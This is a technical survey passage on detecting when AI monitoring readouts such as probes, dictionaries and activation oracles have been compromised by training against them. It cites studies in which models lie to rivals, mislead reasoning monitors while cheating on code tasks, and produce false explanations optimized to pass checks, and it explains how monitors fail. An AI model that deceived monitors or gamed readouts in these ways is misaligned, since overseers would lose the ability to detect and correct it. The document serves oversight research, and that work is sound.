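Dingeto then tested Pythia-160M, the pretrained model described earlier, in which heads made certain words almost perfectly readable to fresh probes. The heads predicted whether each of 64 chosen words had occurred recently. The measured increase in language-modeling loss was 0.010 nats, or about 1% in perplexity, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With 512 words, the increase was 0.14–0.20 nats, or 15–22% in perplexity.

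The heads can reach a low loss without making the model more readable. In the first attempt with 512 words, they did this by always predicting that a word was absent, and newly trained probes could read nothing extra. Giving more weight to the rare cases where a word was present fixed this. Developers also have to keep using the heads during later fine-tuning, but applying them every tenth step preserved most of the added readability.

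Explanations could be false even when the activations were readable. On Pythia, 44% of the words the verbalizer named had occurred, compared with 6% without the heads. A probe that found the same share of the words was right about 80% of the time. The verbalizer evidently failed to express information that the activation contained, so Dingeto recommends checking its claims with a probe.

In a final test, Dingeto optimized false explanations for the reconstruction score by replacing a true word with one that had not occurred, choosing the replacement that kept the score highest. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173, while the chosen word lowered it by 0.022, about 87% less. Probes on the activations still distinguished true words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95 if the model had been trained with the heads, but only 0.51, close to chance, if it had not.

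Dingeto set the probes' threshold on separate data so that 90% of flagged claims would be false, and it still caught 88% of the optimized lies. Without the heads, no threshold reached 90% precision, even against random false words. The heads helped only on the 64 chosen words. For the next 64 words, the AUROC against random false words was 0.66 with the heads and 0.70 without them.

In this test, the optimization could change the explanation but not the activation the probe read. The result therefore supports checking an explanation against a separate readout, but doesn't show that the probe would stay reliable if developers trained the model against it.

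## Whether a readout can show that it has been compromised

Dingeto could check explanations against a separate probe. An operator with only one readout has nothing to check it against, and may hope that the readout's own scores will show when they have become unreliable.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) study when a classifier's accuracy on new data can be determined without labels for that data. They assume complete knowledge of the old data, including its labels, and of the new data except its labels. They prove that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about how the data changed, leaves a single possible p(y | x), the probability that a new case x has the label y.

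Accuracy is the average probability that the classifier's output matches the label. Unlabelled data shows how common each input x is, but not p(y | x), the probability of each label y given that input. If two different versions of p(y | x) both fit the known facts, a classifier can be more accurate under one than under the other.

The invented probe from earlier shows how much the possibilities can differ. Before an update, 50% of texts scored 0.10, 30% scored 0.50 and 20% scored 0.90. Suppose that after the update the shares are 61.5%, 27% and 11.5%.

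| Assumption about what changed | Bad texts overall | Bad texts among those scoring 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Each score still means what it did | 20% | 65% |
| Only the base rate changed | 5% | 22% |
| Bad and good texts may now score differently | Anything from 0 to 100% | Anything from 0 to 100% |

Garg and colleagues give an example using the first two assumptions, covariate shift and label shift. A method that is right under one is wrong under the other, and it is impossible to tell from the data which assumption holds. A compromised readout belongs in the last row.

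Estimates of a classifier's error rate on new data can still be useful without labels for that data, if the change is of a familiar kind. Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the classifier's error rate on those cases. The share of new cases below the same threshold is the estimate of the new error rate. On most of their benchmarks, the estimates were off by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points on average. When the new data contained subpopulations absent from training, the best version of the method was off by about 7 to 18 points.

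This method would probably do worse when a model is trained against the readout. If training makes the readout score bad cases as good with high confidence, fewer cases fall below the confidence threshold, so the estimated error rate drops while the true rate rises.

### Changes in the distribution of scores

The simplest warning sign is a change in how often each score occurs. One common measure is the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions. In the example above, this gap is 11.5 percentage points, because the share of texts scoring 0.10 rose from 50% to 61.5%. An operator needs only a record of old scores to compute it.

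On live traffic, such a gap may arise because users have started asking about other things. Scoring the same stored texts before and after an update, as Shire and Kim did, rules out that explanation.

The distribution of scores can also stay the same when high scores no longer indicate bad texts. Of the invented probe's 200 texts, 40 score 0.90, and 26 of those are bad. If training lowers 20 of those bad texts to 0.10 and raises 20 good texts from 0.10 to 0.90, the distribution doesn't change, but only 6 of the 40 texts at 0.90 are now bad. That is 15%, which is below the base rate of 26%.

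Even a large change in a readout can be mistaken for success. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the scores from the frozen harmfulness probes fell just as they would have if the model had become harmless, but a separate judge still rated the model's answers above 0.40 on average on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. This happened with every type of frozen probe, including sets of 16 nonlinear ones.

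### Distance from normal activations

Another approach ignores the readout's score and asks whether the activation itself is unusual. The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ),

where x is the activation, μ is the average of a set of normal activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a step count for more in directions where normal activations vary little. If the standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, independent direction, moving 5 units from the average gives a distance of 0.5 in the first direction and 5 in the second.

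*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses this distance in a safety filter for language models. The filter raises an alarm if an input is farther than a set threshold from both the average safe example and the average unsafe one. *TrustMix* (2026) leaves out the square root and, for deeper networks, averages the result over several layers. This gave a better signal than the last layer alone.

The measure doesn't need examples of failures, but it needs more normal activations than each activation has entries, because otherwise Σ has no inverse. An alarm shows only that a case is unfamiliar. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models, which are language models that classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training data, including scheming and lying about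 the use of software tools. They set each threshold so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations would trigger an alarm.

| Monitor | Failures caught, average of seven kinds | False alarms on harmless Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| One guard model | 38.8% | 0% |
| Highest score from five guard models | 37.1% | 0% |
| Guard model plus Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| The same, with 20 Swahili conversations added to the normal set | 44.8% | 7.6% |

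Adding the distance helped on average, but the combined monitor caught only 1.8% of insecure code cases and less than 10% of either kind of deception about tools. The Swahili result shows that harmless but unfamiliar inputs easily trigger false alarms, but also that a few examples were enough to fix most of the problem.

When a model is trained or optimized against a probe, measuring how far its activations lie from normal ones can reveal that an update has moved them into a region absent from the probe's training data. This measure can miss bad cases that move into the normal region. Suppose that, along the probe's direction, the logits of harmless answers have an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, while those of harmful answers average +2. A typical harmful answer is then 4 standard deviations from the harmless average. If training lowers the logits of harmful answers by 4, that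 distance falls to zero, so the probe can no longer detect harm and the distance gives no warning of the failure. Bailey and colleagues found that deliberate search can also defeat detectors of unusual activations.

### Dictionary reconstruction error

A sparse autoencoder provides a similar warning if it can't rebuild an activation accurately or needs unusual features to do so. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the two signs in one number, which they call the energy score:

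energy(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σᵢ fᵢ log( (1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ ).

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, s is the median squared error on the dictionary's training data, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which that feature was active. A feature active on one training example in 1,000 adds about 6.9 times its strength, and one active on half of them adds nothing.

Suresh and colleagues tested the underlying idea by adding typos to text. In a small model trained on stories without typos, putting one in every word increased the number of active features by almost 30%. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 5% of the words of exam questions lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0% and also increased the number of active features. The count is informative only for dictionaries in which the number of active features can vary, which excludes TopK dictionaries.

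These tests changed the inputs but not the model. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five rounds, each on text written by the previous round's model, and trained control models on ordinary text for just as long. In Pythia and in Gemma's later layers, dictionaries from before the first round became steadily worse at reconstructing the activations, relative to the controls. Gemma's early layer was hardly affected. Reconstruction error therefore did give a warning of drift, although each sequence of models was trained only once.

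Training the dictionaries further on the new activations removed most of the extra error. In Pythia, classifiers that used all the features then did about as well as in the control, but those restricted to the one, two or five most useful features still did worse. The information was still there, but spread over more features. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind.

Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen using a simplified, linear autoencoder. Let the columns of W be its feature directions, at right angles to one another and of length 1, so that the reconstruction of x is WWᵀx. If a rotation Q mixes the features, the new reconstruction uses

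(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ,

which is the same as before. The individual strengths can still change completely, as in the earlier example of an update that split complaints across two features. An alarm set on one feature might then no longer go off, with no increase in the reconstruction error.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* reports a similar result for an image-text model whose dictionary was not retrained. Penalizing changes to the activations during fine-tuning kept the reconstruction error low, but the overlap between the features active before and after fine-tuning was only 0.67. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary's features still have their old meanings, although a rise in the error is good evidence that the dictionary is out of date.

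### Agreement between repeated answers

For an activation oracle, the closest equivalent is agreement between repeated answers to the same question. Measuring it requires no labels, and Torrielli and colleagues found that ten samples give most of the benefit of twenty. If an update makes the activations hard for the oracle to interpret, its answers may vary more, and low agreement would then be a useful warning.

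High agreement between answers is less informative, because an oracle with a blind spot can repeat the same mistake. The activations can also contain information about the secret word even when no answer is correct. When none of the twenty answers named the word, Torrielli and colleagues could still recover it about a quarter of the time by having the oracle score a list of candidates. The oracle's stated confidence is no substitute for measuring agreement, since it was useless even without a known blind spot.

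### Comparing an old probe with a fresh one

Score distributions, distances, reconstruction errors and repeated answers all come from the readout and the activations, so the limit that Garg and colleagues proved applies to them all. Overcoming that limit requires outside information, such as labels or a readout with different weaknesses.

With labelled cases from the updated model, an operator can test the old probe and train a fresh one for comparison:

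| Old probe | Fresh probe | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks well | Ranks well | The ranking survived on these cases, though calibration may not have |
| Ranks badly | Ranks well | Drift |
| Ranks badly | Ranks badly | Erasure, or information that this kind of probe can't read |
| Ranks well | Ranks badly | Too few labels for the fresh probe, or unsuitable ones |

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* points out that the failure can't be seen without such a test. Fresh probes can succeed after a model has been trained directly against probes, as well as after ordinary fine-tuning. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trained models against repeatedly updated probes. Fresh linear probes then detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original model. They succeeded even when the training had used nonlinear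 probes, so the training had not hidden the information from linear ones.

The comparison can mislead if the labelled cases are poorly chosen. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned either one. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe that has learned the required answer will rank the true bits in exactly the wrong order.

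This happened with a Gemma model that learned through rewards to lie to rivals. A probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, but a probe trained on labelled conversations of both kinds had an AUROC of 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may simply have read a copy of the bit, which the prompt stated. Even so, the information had clearly not been erased. An auditor who saw only the first probe's result could easily have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth.

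The same problem can create a gap between probes even when the model hasn't changed. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 different system prompts and, under each prompt, trained a fresh probe on conversations with allies. The fresh probes' AUROC on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. At the most extreme, a fresh probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same conversations, although both were perfectly accurate with allies. Labelled cases should therefore include some where the property of interest is present without its likely stand-ins, and some where the stand-ins are present without the property.

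### Disagreement with another kind of readout

A second readout can reveal that the first has failed if training has not affected both in the same way. In *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (ICML 2026), models that had learned to mislead a monitor of their written reasoning continued to cheat on programming tasks, but linear probes on their activations still caught a high share of the cheating. The models weren't trained against the probes, so the result doesn't show that probes are harder to fool than text monitors. Rewarding models for low probe scores might have made the probes fail while the text monitor still caught the cheating.

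Disagreement can separate cases that a flag rate cannot. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, a probe flagged 19 after training, either because the model had improved or because the probe now missed 90 of 100 bad answers. Suppose a second readout catches 80% of bad answers, including those that the probe misses, and wrongly flags 1% of good ones:

| Situation | Flagged by the probe | Cleared by the probe but flagged by the second readout |
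|---|---|---|
| Before training | 99 | 17 |
| The model has improved | 19 | 11 |
| The probe has failed | 19 | 81 |
| The probe has failed, and the second readout catches only 10% of what it misses | 19 | 18 |

The jump to 81 disagreements would be hard to overlook, and counting disagreements requires no labels. But this check relies on the second readout's error rates staying the same. In the last row they have changed, and the number of disagreements is almost the same as before training.

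Two readouts trained on the same data often make the same mistakes. The five guard models that Feng and colleagues combined did slightly worse than one alone because their scores were highly correlated. Garg and colleagues tested a method that estimates a classifier's error rate from how often the classifier disagrees with a second copy trained on the same data from a different random start. On unfamiliar subpopulations, the estimates were off by 21 to 30 percentage points. A readout that uses other inputs or other training data is a better check. Similarly, an independently trained reconstructor exposed the private codes in text explanations.

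### A labelled audit

The most direct check is to draw a random sample of the answers that the readout has cleared and have someone label them. If a share p of the cleared answers are bad, the probability that a sample of n contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the example with the failed probe, 9.2% of cleared answers are bad. A correctly labelled sample of 50 then contains at least one bad answer with a probability of 1 − 0.908⁵⁰, or about 99%. Smaller shares take many more labels to detect:

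| Bad answers among those cleared | Sample of 50 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 3% | 26% |

If the sample contains no bad answers, the same formula gives an upper limit on p. The 95% limit is the value of p at which a sample of n answers would have only a 5% chance of being clean, and it is approximately 3/n. This is about 1% for 300 clean answers and about 6% for 50. A clean sample of 50 is therefore good evidence that the probe has not failed as badly as in the example, but it could easily miss a smaller decline.

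These figures hold only if every cleared answer is equally likely to be sampled. Checking only the cleared answers with the highest scores, which are closest to the threshold, could miss the bad ones, because training against the probe may have given them some of the lowest scores. Likewise, if all the bad answers are in a language that the sample leaves out, no number of labels will reveal them.

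Unequal chances are acceptable if the auditor knows them and corrects for them. This makes it possible to use a warning signal to save labels. In the example, the second readout flagged 81 of the 981 answers that the failed probe had cleared. Suppose reviewers label 40 of those 81 and find 36 bad, then label 60 of the other 900 and find one. The estimated number of bad answers is

81 × 36/40 + 900 × 1/60 ≈ 88,

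or 9.0% of the cleared answers, close to the true 9.2%. The sample from the other 900 is essential, because without it the estimate would leave out whatever both readouts missed.

The labels must also be independent of the readout. If the labeller makes the same mistakes as the probe, the audit will find nothing, however large it is. Even a labeller with unrelated mistakes weakens the result. One who recognises only a fifth of bad answers has a 60% chance, rather than 99%, of finding any among the 50, and a clean result on 300 answers rules out only a share of bad answers above about 5%. A labeller who wrongly marks 2% of good answers as bad will probably report at least one bad answer in a sample of 50 even if there are none, so a second reviewer should check any that the first one reports.

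The label also has to describe what the operator cares about. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that its probes detected whether a prompt had put the model in a deceptive setting, not whether the model had deceived anyone. Such a probe would look accurate if the labels were based on the prompt, but checking it against labels based on the answers would show that it doesn't detect successful deception.

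An audit of cleared answers measures what the readout misses, but fully testing calibration requires random samples from the whole range of scores, including flagged answers. If an auditor labels 100 answers from a bin where 65% are bad, the observed frequency of bad answers has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that a score of 0.90 is far too high, but not to distinguish 0.65 from 0.70.

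### Rare and hidden behaviour

Random audits require many labels when failures are rare. If one cleared answer in 100,000 is bad, an auditor needs about 300,000 labels for a 95% chance of finding at least one. That failure rate may still be too high where a single failure could do great harm.

A clean audit also applies only to the kind of traffic that was sampled. The 3/n limit doesn't cover a model that behaves badly only in response to an unusual request that nobody made during the audit, or someone later searching for inputs that the readout misreads. Sampling from real use is safer than staging a test, because a model that recognises the test may behave differently, but sampling can't include situations that haven't happened yet.

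Some properties, such as whether a model has a hidden goal, are hard to label because reviewers can't check them directly, the way they can check whether an answer is false or a program contains a security flaw. Researchers can instead train models with a known secret, as in the experiments on activation oracles, and check whether the readout reveals it. The measured error rates then apply to planted secrets and may not carry over to a goal that a model acquired in ordinary training.
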